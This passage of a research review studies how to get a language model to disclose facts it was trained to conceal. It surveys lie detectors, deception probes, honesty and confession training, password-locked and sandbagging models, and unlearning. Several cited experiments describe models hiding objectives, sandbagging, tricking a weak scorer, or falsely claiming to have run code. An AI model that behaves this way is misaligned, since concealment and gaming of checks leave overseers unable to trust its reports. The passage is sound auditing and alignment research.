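With $G = 100$, 300 examples leave about 5% of the switches closed and 460 leave about 1%. To reach a disclosure rate $\tau$, a developer needs about $G \ln\frac{1}{1-\tau}$ examples:

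| Switches | 90% disclosure | 95% disclosure | 99% disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 23 | 30 | 46 |
| 100 | 230 | 300 | 460 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 4,600 |

Donoway and colleagues compare teaching a skill with many parts to the coupon collector's problem. If each example opens one of 100 switches at random, opening them all takes about 519 examples on average, because later examples mostly land on switches that are already open. A developer who knew which switch each example opens could open all 100 with 100 examples.

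The effect of a few examples depends on how many facts share a switch. If the model's 100 company facts fall into ten groups of ten, with one switch per group, training on 20 random facts should open about nine of the ten switches, and the model would state about 70 of the 80 held-out facts. If every fact has its own switch, the same 20 examples would open only 20 switches, and the model would state none of the 80. More examples would then help only with the facts they mention, which the developer already knows, so targeted data can uncover something new only if facts share switches.

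Two changes make the toy model more realistic and less encouraging. First, a switch may need more than one example to open. If each switch needs two, 300 examples leave about 20 of 100 switches closed instead of 5, and getting down to 5 takes about 470 examples.

The second is unequal groups. Suppose one switch controls half the facts and 50 small ones control the other half. The first few examples would take the disclosure rate to about 50%, after which it would climb slowly. If a switch controls one fact in a thousand, there is a 74% chance that 300 random examples will all miss it. Missing it would barely change the disclosure rate, though an auditor may care most about such a rare case. Donoway and colleagues make the general point, using a mixture of separate kinds of input, that a rule that applies to a small share of cases raises the average only in proportion to that share.

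The number of switches corresponds to the complexity term $d$ in the bounds. For a set of questions with one from each group, the switches can produce all $2^G$ patterns of stating and denying, so the class of rules has a VC dimension of $G$, however many weights the model has. The toy model gives a smaller number of examples than the bounds because it describes average progress and doesn't allow for an unlucky draw of examples. For $G = 100$, the toy model reaches 95% disclosure on average after 300 examples, while the earlier formula for a finite list of rules gives about 1,450 for a 95% chance of at least 95% disclosure.

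A developer could estimate $G$ with a small pilot experiment. If a share $s$ of the held-out facts is still concealed after $n$ examples, then $G \approx n/\ln(1/s)$. For example, if 60% are still concealed after 50 examples, the estimate is about 100 switches. This assumes that the groups are equal in size and the examples are random, so the developer should check the estimate at several values of $n$. If it keeps growing, the model has probably stopped concealing a few large groups but still conceals many small ones.

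### Evidence from lie detectors

No experiment has measured how many separate mechanisms control a model's concealment. The closest evidence comes from attempts to detect lies. If all lies share one mechanism, a detector trained on some of them should detect the rest.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a large scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment research blog. They collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight model families in 12 settings that pressured a model to lie. In some settings a model contradicted a fact it had stated correctly elsewhere. In others it pretended to be bad at chess, agreed with a user's mistake, or gave a false account of its reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with low-rank adapters to answer the question "Did you lie?" with one letter. They trained the models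 on half of the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half.

The detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On kinds of lie included in the training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75, little better than the same models scored with a prompt and no training.

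Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a more varied mix of lies closed the gap. This is roughly what we would expect if there were many switches, because a few hundred examples would flip only the ones they touch. Where training did transfer, the two kinds of lie seemed similar. For example, a detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that pretended to be weak at chess, and both lies are false claims of inability. Training on factual lies did not help with lies told while playing a role.

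Hopkins and colleagues give other possible reasons for the failure, which make it weaker evidence about switches. A model that picks an answer because of a planted hint may have no access to that cause when it explains its answer, so it may not be hiding anything. Some answers labelled as lies may be reflexes or the result of a changed belief. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5, a stronger model, reviewed them with the full background information. A detector trained on such labels might learn superficial features of each setting even if the model had a single, general sense of when it was lying.

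Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning, while the smaller models performed near chance. The larger model apparently needed no examples to recognise these lies. This fits the idea that large models need less training because they already have more to elicit, though performance did not rise steadily with size.

### Evidence from inside the model

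A more direct method is to train a probe, a simple classifier (usually a weighted sum) that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model is being deceptive. Researchers commonly give the model the same statement under two instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, and fit the probe to tell the two cases apart.

A change of subject seems to pose little difficulty. *Rift* (2026) reports results for probes on a small Qwen model, each trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested on the other two. All six pairings scored a perfect 1.000. However, the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probes may have detected the template.

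Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, based on 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. Changing the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for changing the facts in the training statements.

The kind of deception mattered much more. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for 16 kinds, including concealment, bluffing, evasion and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A probe based on a generic instruction to deceive averaged 0.689 on the same scale as AUROC. Using the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one set of lies about well-known facts, the generic probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, and the best specialised probe scored 0.697. These gains are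 probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing every probe's results on it.

The 16 kinds needed fewer than 16 mechanisms, though. When Natarajan and colleagues grouped the probes by how similarly they scored the same answers, the deception probes fell into four clusters. Concealment was in a cluster with bluffing, overt lies and partial truths, while evasion and white lies were in another. If switches follow these clusters, $G$ would be closer to four than to 100.

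The censored Qwen models provide some evidence for a shared mechanism. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on 306 pairs of neutral statements unrelated to Chinese politics, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, with instructions to give true or false information. These probes also flagged false answers on censored political topics. On the smaller model, they did nearly as well as asking the model to classify its own answers, and on the larger one they did somewhat worse. The test was not completely blind, because the researchers chose the instructions and the layer of the network by performance on datasets that included some censored questions.

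General and specific mechanisms may well coexist. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds some patterns of activity that signal truth across many domains and others that work in only one. The general patterns were good for detection, but the specific ones worked better for changing what the model said. One explanation in the paper is that a general pattern is just a sum of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that being able to detect deception did not guarantee being able to control it. It cites a related result by Galeone and colleagues, who found that the activity representing a model's recognition of a subject was independent of the activity behind its refusal to discuss it.

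A single detector that catches every lie would show that the model represents its lies in a common way, but not that one switch controls them, as the switch model claims, because a detector can work without identifying what causes the lies. Evidence from probes therefore probably makes concealment look more unified than a developer will find it when trying to change the model's answers.

On balance, the evidence points to several switches, divided more by the kind of concealment than by its subject. If so, a generic honesty set should involve the same kind of concealment as the target. Self-report examples deal with invented falsehoods, whereas the company model claims ignorance. Training on false claims of inability carried over from drawing to chess, so trivia examples might transfer better if the assistant first claims not to know an answer and then gives it. Nobody has tested this directly.

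### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

If eliciting a behaviour takes less change than teaching it, the amount of change needed could reveal what a model is hiding. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to audit models. The method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a random fraction of an adapter's trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should soon show it openly, while a model without it should struggle to learn it under the same limit. The method uses 200 to 500 examples and, by default, 100 training steps. The main score is the strength of the behaviour under this limit divided by its strength when all the adapter's weights can change.

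The first test used five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a bad habit such as ignoring obvious risks or leaving a task unfinished. The habit appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Five control models always behaved well. Ten standard attacks, including forcing the opening words of the model's reply, did not distinguish the two groups. After training on 450 examples with 5% of the weights, every model with a hidden habit showed it more strongly than its control.

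Kane and colleagues then trained each of the five models on all five sets of examples. At 5% of the weights, four of the models recovered nearly all of their own habit but not of the others' habits. The exception was the model that left tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the five learned easily.

Kane and colleagues ran a harder test on models from AuditBench that had been separately trained not to confess. They screened 13 of these models and kept the seven that clearly displayed their hidden behaviour when suitably prompted. The 200 examples for each model showed a related behaviour rather than the hidden one. For a model that invents references on AI safety, for instance, the examples attributed a paper to the wrong author. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than the ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10–20% of the adapter's weights.

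The method also worked on behaviours that no researcher had planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress during long conversations. Training 15–25% of the adapter's weights brought this out in full in Gemma, but not in the Qwen and OLMo models used for comparison. A newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. With 5% of the weights trained, it reached 64% of its fully trained score for this behaviour, and 0% for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An earlier automated search had found no prompt that produced either of these last two behaviours, after about a million attempts for the outbursts and 920,000 for the drug advice.

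Kane and colleagues caution that they have not compared the method with other auditing tools under realistic conditions or measured how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. An auditor must already suspect a behaviour to write examples of it, and it is unclear how closely the examples must match. A positive result also does not establish when the model would show the behaviour on its own. The findings are further limited because the screening excluded six models, including those with subtler habits such as flattery and a secret political loyalty.

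The most encouraging result for disclosure comes from AuditBench. Its models had been trained not to confess to a behaviour but were still ready to display it, and a few hundred loosely related examples were enough to expose it. We would expect this if concealment were a shallow change that left the underlying behaviour in place.

But a model can display a behaviour without reporting it. A model that starts inventing authors in every answer has not admitted that it invents references, and may still deny it when asked. Concealed facts are even harder to elicit, because an auditor can write examples of flattery but not of a fact that nobody has found yet. The experiments also varied the number of weights, not the number of examples, so they give no estimate of $n^*$.

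When Kane and colleagues let all the adapter's weights change, the gap between the models closed because the controls learned the behaviour too. Honesty training that lets all these weights change might likewise teach a model to admit to things it has never done. Restricting which weights can change could favour true admissions over false ones, since a true admission draws on something the model already has. This is still a conjecture, and testing it would require repeating the experiment with admissions in place of behaviours and with control models that have nothing to admit.

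## Does honesty training on unrelated subjects uncover concealed facts?

Training a model to answer honestly about unrelated subjects often leads it to reveal some of the facts it was concealing. Several experiments measure this effect as $D(0, m)$, the disclosure a developer gets from $m$ generic honesty examples and no targeted ones. The results range from almost no disclosure to full disclosure, and the content of the generic examples seems to matter more than their number.

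### Self-report fine-tuning

*Spilling the Beans* tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers took 385 high-school-level questions in 12 subjects and made two training examples from each, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, for a total of 770. One question asks for the term for cell death caused by injury or disease. In the first version, the assistant answers "necrosis" and, when asked, confirms that this was true. In the second, it answers "apoptosis", a different kind of cell death, and then admits that this was false. The model trained on both the answers and the follow-up reports, so it learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. On new questions, it answered falsely 39% of the time and correctly reported whether an answer was true 96% of the time.

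The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden second objective. In one, a travel assistant books flights for conference visitors and secretly favours American Airlines despite its much higher prices. In another, a tutor tries to get the user's email address. The system prompt contained the objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. The researchers questioned the model after each task, which could run to 150 turns, and after control runs with no hidden objective.

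They scored the answers by F1, which combines two rates:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The recall $R$ is the share of cases with a hidden objective in which the model admits to having one, and the precision $P$ is the share of its admissions that are true. Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective when asked the most direct question, so it scored 0. Afterwards it scored 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of control cases. If there were no false admissions, 0.98 would mean that the model admitted to about 96% of its hidden objectives.

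The researchers tried two questions on each of four topics, and the topic made a large difference:

| Topic of the two questions | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objectives | 0.00 and 0.02 | 0.98 and 0.96 |
| Honesty and transparency | 0.03 and 0.13 | 0.84 and 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.13 and 0.02 | 0.89 and 0.81 |
| Harm | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.32 and 0.55 |

Questions about harm worked worst, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking expensive flights, are not obviously harmful.

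A model can admit to having a secret objective and still refuse to say what it is, so the researchers split each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least half of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. Interrogations worked best when they started with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones. Asking "What is your secret objective?" without that start led to more denials. In three of the four tasks, the trained model revealed just as much when the system prompt also supplied a harmless cover story. It also pursued the hidden objectives as often as before, so the training had not simply removed them.

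But these objectives were in the prompt, where the model could read them throughout the interrogation, and had not been trained into its weights. In one variation, the original GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks, and the trained model then answered the questions with access to the transcript. The trained model still scored 0.90 on the direct question, although it had never pursued the objective itself. The experiment shows that honesty training can make a model report what it reads, despite an order not to. The company model from the first section would have to report facts stored in its weights, despite having been trained to deny them. *Spilling the Beans* warns that trained-in objectives may behave differently, and that a model might pursue one without being able to describe it.

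A model might also reveal a confidential objective because it has become less obedient. To check this, the researchers wrote 247 prompts in which a user's request conflicts with a system instruction and neither involves lying. GPT-4.1 followed the system instruction 72% of the time before the training and 61% afterwards, and learning to give wrong answers caused the drop.

Disobedience is probably not the main explanation, though, because the accuracy of the admissions also matters. When the researchers reversed a random 10% of the admissions, the model disclosed less about its hidden objectives. They also built a training set from questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. In one version, the assistant's second reply agreed with the truth, so it disowned answers that the model believed, and most of the benefit disappeared. When the second reply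 agreed with the model's belief instead, most of the benefit returned. The assistant's first replies were the same in both versions, so any disobedience they taught should have been similar.

This result supports judging a model's honesty by what it believes. It also means that training a model to disown its sincere mistakes may teach it something other than honesty.

### Models trained to lie

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested honesty training on trained concealment in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025). They used 32 model organisms with various forms of dishonesty and measured honesty in five settings, three of them with models explicitly trained to lie. The honesty data was unrelated to these settings. In a typical example, a prompt encourages the assistant to deceive, and the assistant gives an honest account when asked.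 Unlike the self-report data, these examples did not train the model to give false answers first.

Honesty training raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and combining it with prompts that asked for honesty raised the average to 65%, according to the summary in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* (2025). The training alone closed about a third of the gap between the starting rate and 100%, and training plus prompting closed about half.

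This is the most direct evidence that honesty training can reduce trained concealment without targeted examples. After a model learns to lie about a particular fact, training it on honest answers about other things makes it lie about that fact less often. If the company model behaved like the average in these tests, generic data alone would reach a target of 50% but fall well short of 90%. The comparison is rough because the honesty rate is a share of answers rather than of held-out facts, and the average over five settings could combine large gains in some with small ones in others.

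Some of the models that stayed "dishonest" may also have had no true belief to report, which is a common doubt about model organisms. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms whose hidden beliefs they could verify in their written reasoning. Repeating the honesty training on those models would show more clearly whether it uncovers concealed facts.

The honesty training improved lie detection less than it improved honesty. When Wang and colleagues asked a model to classify its own statements, it detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82, and using an honesty-trained model as the classifier raised this only to 0.88. A model may be able to lie less without a general ability to recognise lies, which could explain why honesty training spread further here than the lie-detection training that Hopkins and colleagues tried.

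### Censored models and the ordinary-chat control

There is better evidence that the censored Chinese models contain the concealed knowledge, because it sometimes appears in their answers. Casademunt and colleagues chose their questions with this in mind. They generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, asked Qwen3-32B each question five times, and kept 100 with low average accuracy, limiting the number from any one topic. They used ten to tune their methods and 90 for the final test. To get reference facts, they had the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini answer each test question 20 times, then kept the facts that came up at least three times and that another model had checked.

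The study's largest gain was in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which revealed 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% after. The net gain is almost two-thirds of the facts the model had initially failed to reveal. Casademunt and colleagues counted a fact as revealed if the ten pooled answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. An auditor who asked only once would usually learn less. The larger Qwen3-32B also improved, but by less. No method in the study, with or without training, eliminated false answers.

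The additional facts came from the models' own knowledge, but it is less clear whether they came out because the models had become more honest. As a control, Casademunt and colleagues trained the models on ordinary chat from Alpaca, which also made the answers more truthful, though honesty data worked better. Perhaps any further training removes some of the censorship, or helpful replies to ordinary requests encourage honesty in general. Training on the same Alpaca questions with replies written by a DeepSeek model lowered the honesty scores. These comparisons between datasets are only rough because they rest on the ten tuning questions.

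The study also put honest examples in the prompt, with no training. Before each censored question, the prompt included questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and correct answers that the model itself had given. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and then declined. Random chat in place of the honest examples also helped noticeably, so a long conversation before the sensitive question may account for much of the effect. Examples in a prompt may not have the same effect as examples in training, but the peak is a reason to doubt that more generic honesty data will always lead to more disclosure.

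A stricter control on the same 90 questions gave a negative result. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training models on guesses about an author's gender, with true final answers in some versions and false ones in others. In one false version, the reasoning favours a female author but the final answer is "male". The training changed how the models answered questions about Chinese censorship, but the change was the same whether the final answers in training were true or false.

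If false labels have the same effect as true ones, the effect can't be due to honesty. This doesn't show that honesty data are useless, because a model has little reason to lie about an unknown author's gender, and the true labels may have had no dishonesty to correct. But if disclosure rises after honesty training, a developer would need to compare the rise with the effect of training on ordinary chat or on false answers before attributing it to the honesty of the data.

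### Why the model must be inclined to lie on the training questions

Honesty training should spread to other subjects only if the model would otherwise have answered at least some of the training questions dishonestly. For example, training the company model to answer "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France changes almost nothing, because the model already gives that answer.

If a model already gives the honest answer with a probability of 99%, its surprise at that answer (the measure from the previous section) is $-\log_2 0.99$, or about 0.014 bits. If it would lie nine times out of ten, the surprise is 3.3 bits, over 200 times as much. A model therefore learns little from questions it already answers honestly, however many there are.

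The revised version of *Spilling the Beans* tests this condition. In the original method, the model trains on both the false answer and the admission. The researchers repeated the experiment but trained the model only on the admissions, so the false answers appeared in the conversation but the model never learned to produce them. Detection of hidden objectives fell sharply in two of the four tasks, and interrogation recovered none of the details in any task. Some of the effect returned when the researchers added a system prompt telling the assistant to answer falsely.

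This is probably because GPT-4.1 already admitted factual errors reliably. Before any training, it correctly reported whether a given answer was true 99% of the time. When the researchers trained it to give wrong answers half the time, without training it to admit them, this accuracy fell to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Learning to answer falsely had apparently also made the model less honest about its answers. In the full method, training on admissions corrects this new dishonesty, and the correction spreads to hidden objectives.

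The condition rules out plain trivia as honesty data for the company model. If the model conceals only company facts, it will already answer other questions honestly, and its behaviour will fit the rule "honest except about the company". The developer first has to produce some dishonesty outside the target domain. Wang and colleagues did this with prompts that encouraged deception, and *Spilling the Beans* did it by training the model to answer falsely. In both cases, the developer hopes that this dishonesty has something in common with the kind they want to remove.

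How the model interprets the training examples also seems to matter. In another variation, the researchers added a system prompt to every self-report example. When the prompt told the assistant to admit factual mistakes when asked, the model disclosed no details in two of the four tasks. We would expect an obedient model to admit mistakes under that instruction, so there is less reason for its general behaviour to change. A prompt describing an assistant that values honesty above everything else increased disclosure in two tasks.

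Surprise can't be the whole explanation, however. A third system prompt told the assistant always to defend its first answer, which should have made admissions the most surprising. If surprise alone determined how far honesty spreads, this version should have produced the most disclosure, but it increased disclosure in only one of the four tasks.

The Alpaca result is harder to fit to the condition, since ordinary chat contains no lies to correct. Disclosure can probably rise for a reason other than honesty. Censorship is a trained behavior, and unrelated training can disrupt it. The hidden objectives in *Spilling the Beans* depended on an instruction in the prompt, which unrelated training would leave in place, and training on admissions alone did not bring out their details. If this is right, trained concealment could be easier to weaken than prompted concealment in one respect, because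 almost any further training might weaken it. But the same training could also damage the concealed facts, as happened to the hidden instructions in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*.

### Supplied errors and the model's own errors

A model trained to give wrong answers goes on giving them. Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this in 2026 by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 already makes. They asked it thousands of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, ten times each, and kept those it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They used these questions to build matching training sets in which the assistant gives a wrong answer and then admits it was wrong. In one set, the model had never chosen that wrong answer in its ten attempts, while in the other it had. The sets had 1,188 examples each in a multiple-choice format and 976 each in a free-form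 format.

Training on the model's own mistakes preserved its factual accuracy much better than training on supplied errors, but the honesty hardly spread. Chaurasia and colleagues first tested this on 100 new MMLU-Pro questions, each with a right or wrong answer already filled in as the model's reply. They measured how much more often the model admitted an error when the answer was wrong than when it was right. With no pressure to conceal, even the untrained model did well. When told to defend the answer, the untrained model failed, but both trained models still did well. When the models were told to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake, the difference was 48 percentage points for the model trained on supplied errors and 5 for the one trained on its own, which was no better than the untrained model.

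The gap widened on two of the hidden-objective tasks from *Spilling the Beans*, in which a tutor tries to get the user's email address or send the user to a particular link. The model trained on supplied errors scored almost perfectly on admitting that it had a hidden objective, while the others scored much lower. It was also the only model that reliably revealed its objective when asked open questions.

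Chaurasia and colleagues also trained a model on all ten of its sampled answers to each question, right and wrong. In the free-form format this gave 4,880 examples, five times as many as in the supplied-error set, but the resulting model was among those that scored much lower on the hidden-objective tasks. So a larger $m$ does not make up for the wrong kind of example. In terms of the exchange rates in learning theory, a generic example has no fixed value, because two sets built from the same questions can replace very different numbers of targeted examples.

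One possible explanation is that the model believes its own mistakes, so training it to admit them contradicts its beliefs. This would fit the earlier experiment with very hard questions, where admissions spread only when they matched what the model believed. To test it, Chaurasia and colleagues compared two sets of the model's own mistakes, matched for difficulty. The model made the mistakes in one set in 13% of attempts on average, and those in the other in 65%. If belief were the problem, training on the rarer mistakes should have worked better, since the model usually gives a different answer to those questions. But both sets performed about equally, and well below the supplied errors.

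Both trained models rejected unfamiliar wrong answers 89% of the time, which would not be expected if they had only learned to reject whatever they would have said themselves. The model trained on its own errors rejected its own wrong answers more often than the other model did (47% compared with 27%), but its honesty spread less.

Neither test is conclusive. The comparison of rare and frequent mistakes was small and used only one evaluation. All the results come from one model, mostly with one random seed. The model also almost never believes supplied errors, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of an answer's source from the effect of whether the model believes it.

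The condition about lying suggests an explanation that these two tests don't address. A model trained to produce supplied errors has to learn to state things it would never have stated, which is close to learning to lie, and the admissions then correct that. If the errors are its own, the model only has to do what it already does, so it may never become dishonest in a way the admissions could correct. If so, the loss of factual accuracy and the spread of honesty have the same cause, and changing the source of the errors will hardly ever be an easy way to get the honesty without the loss of accuracy. Training on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception, as Wang and colleagues did, looks like a better approach because the lies can come from the prompt.

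### Do confessions improve honesty or thoroughness?

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a form of self-report tried on a larger scale. This early method trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report that lists the instructions it should have followed, including implicit ones, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainty. Another model scores the report for accuracy. OpenAI added this step to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, and then tested the method on new tasks where models sometimes cheat or make things up.

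The trained model, a version of GPT-5-Thinking, confessed somewhat more often to the misbehaviour each test was designed to detect, though it had already confessed fairly well before the training. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have since debated what the training improved.

Honesty may not be the explanation, because neither the training tasks nor the tests gave the model much reason to lie in its report, so there was probably little dishonesty to correct. In their error analysis, OpenAI's researchers found no case in which the model intentionally left out something it had done wrong, either before or after the confession training. The missed confessions seemed to come from confusion or ambiguity.

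The model might, then, have learned to satisfy the particular scorer used in training. OpenAI replied that the tests used a different one. The training scorer judged a report's general accuracy, while the test scorer checked for a specific misdeed, such as deliberately answering questions wrongly. The Anthropic side accepted this and came to favour another explanation, that the trained model writes more thorough reports and so mentions more of what went wrong. This explanation has some support, since the training scorer tended to prefer longer reports and, on some tests, the trained model also became slightly more likely to report misdeeds that had not happened. OpenAI agreed that thoroughness might explain the gain but did not rule out an improvement in honesty as well.

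OpenAI's best evidence for honesty comes from a task in which the model had to write lines with a set number of words. The model learned to trick the weak scorer for its main answer into accepting lines of the wrong length. Over the same period, the rate at which it confessed to having the wrong number of words rose to 100%.

The experiment had no comparison run without confession training. OpenAI expects confessions would have stayed flat in such a run. The Anthropic side thought they might have risen, because a model that learns to cheat may also get better at recognising cheating. The result is compatible with both views. A better test for trained concealment would start with a model that lies in its reports and check whether confession training on other tasks makes it stop.

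Wang and colleagues had less success training models to make honest statements in a separate, specially marked block. They gave the block its own style, and in one version they trained the assistant to lie in its ordinary replies to the same questions it answered honestly in the block. None of this worked better than making the assistant more honest in general and asking it to use the block only at test time. Lies in the ordinary replies tended to spread into the block. OpenAI's larger training runs may overcome this, but there is no good evidence yet that a separate report can reveal a fact the model has been trained to deny.

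The argument for expecting honest confessions is that honesty takes less effort than inventing a consistent lie. A reader commenting on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepted that this is probably true today but doubted that it will hold for long. Confession training can work well while models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with. Once they can predict this, a report that everything is fine becomes as hard to check as the work itself. Concealed facts already present this problem. If the company model reports that it has withheld nothing, a scorer who doesn't know the remaining 80 facts can't mark the report wrong.

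## How much do examples from the target domain add?

Targeted examples may bring out facts that a model still conceals after training on generic honesty data. To measure how much they help, a researcher can split the concealed facts into two halves, train the model on some facts from one half, and test it on the other.

### The split-half experiment

Suppose the company model knows 1,000 facts instead of 100. The researcher picks 500 at random as a training pool and keeps the other 500 for testing. The researcher trains copies of the same concealing model on 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 facts from the pool, always with the same $m$ generic examples, and measures each copy's disclosure rate on the test facts. With 500 test facts, the standard error of that rate is at most about 2.2 percentage points. Because the choice of training facts affects the result, the researcher should repeat the training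 for each number of facts with several random draws.

The gain from $n$ targeted examples is

$$D(n, m) - D(0, m+n),$$

which compares them with the same number of extra generic examples. Without this comparison, the effect of simply training on more data would count as an effect of the targeted facts.

A third set of runs should replace the honesty data with ordinary chat written by whoever wrote the honest answers, because the writer can affect the results. Casademunt and colleagues found that the original Alpaca replies made censored Qwen models more forthcoming than DeepSeek's replies did, and they suspect the original replies worked partly by teaching the models non-Chinese values. They also found that honesty data written by Qwen generally worked better than honesty data written by Claude.

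The researcher also needs to give every run the same number of training steps, because one pass through 256 facts produces many more updates than one pass through four. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier benchmark on recovering removed knowledge had compared runs with unequal numbers of steps. Text on the removed topic had seemed to work best in that benchmark, but most of its advantage disappeared when the numbers of steps were equal. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak.

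No published study appears to have measured how much examples from the target domain add when training a model to be honest. *Spilling the Beans* calls the question of how data affect the spread of honesty "mostly an open question". The closest measurements come from models that hide a skill, models trained to forget facts, and models trained to censor themselves.

### Skills locked behind a password

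In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good solutions, with no password in the prompts, and tested them on new problems.

On tasks with long answers (writing code, solving competition mathematics problems and explaining errors in code), a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. A choice among four options carries at most two bits. An honest answer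 about the company would also be short, but it would look very different from a denial, whereas a right letter looks much like a wrong one. It is therefore hard to predict whether the company model would resemble the long-answer case or the multiple-choice case.

The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Locked models trained on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, often stayed far below their full performance no matter how many solutions they saw. If a developer's honest answers about the company contained many errors, adding more answers might not help either.

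After 512 demonstrations from a single area of mathematics, or a single level of difficulty, the models recovered as much performance on the other areas or levels as if they had been trained on examples from all of them. Training on code also restored performance in mathematics, and vice versa. On MMLU, transfer depended on the subject. Transfer was about as strong when each domain had its own password as when they shared one, which suggests that the separate passwords had not created fully independent locks. However, the locks with separate passwords worked less well to begin with.

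Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where a developer can grade answers but has no good ones to show the model. In the simplest method, the model produced 640 attempts, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times, for 32,000 graded attempts. This recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining errors. It worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated one so weak that it rarely solved a problem, because there was almost nothing to reward. A model that almost never reveals a concealed fact would present the same difficulty. The censored Qwen models, which sometimes answer correctly, would be easier to train this way.

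These locks may be unusually easy to remove because fine-tuning added them to a finished model. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Even training on the weak model's own poor answers slightly improved performance on two of the four main tasks, much as ordinary chat loosened the censorship in Qwen.

Concealed skills differ from concealed facts mainly because many problems call for the same skill. One worked solution can train the model to solve problems properly again, which improves its answers to every test problem. Facts are separate, so a model could disclose one while still denying the next. The MMLU questions are the closest to separate facts, and they took the most examples.

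*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could tell which models were sandbagging, meaning deliberately performing below their ability. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. "Cedar" imitated a smaller model on almost every task unless it saw a password, while "Oak" did so only on hacking puzzles. The auditors first worked from transcripts, prompts and probes. They judged one of the five models correctly and recommended Cedar as the only one fit for deployment.

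Once the auditors could also train the models, their estimated probability that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%, while their estimate for Oak fell from 93% to 49%. They judged only two of the five models correctly, though later analysis showed that they could have identified Oak as a sandbagger with more time. This is weak evidence because there were only two sandbaggers, but it fits the prediction from learning theory that selective concealment is harder to reverse than blanket denial.

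### Facts that models were trained to forget

Machine unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. In practice it often only suppresses the knowledge, which makes the model similar to one that conceals what it knows. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for suppression with a design very close to the split-half experiment. After training a model to unlearn a set of facts, they retrained it on 628 of them (four-fifths) and tested it on the remaining 157.

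The test works only if the 628 facts give no information about the 157. Deeb and Roger therefore chose facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They filtered a set of questions on dangerous knowledge to remove items that shared information. They also invented people with random birth years, which can't be inferred from one another. As a check, they retrained a model that had never seen these birth years, and its best score on the test questions was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If an unlearned model does much better than this after retraining, the answers must still have been in its weights.

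They measured success with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

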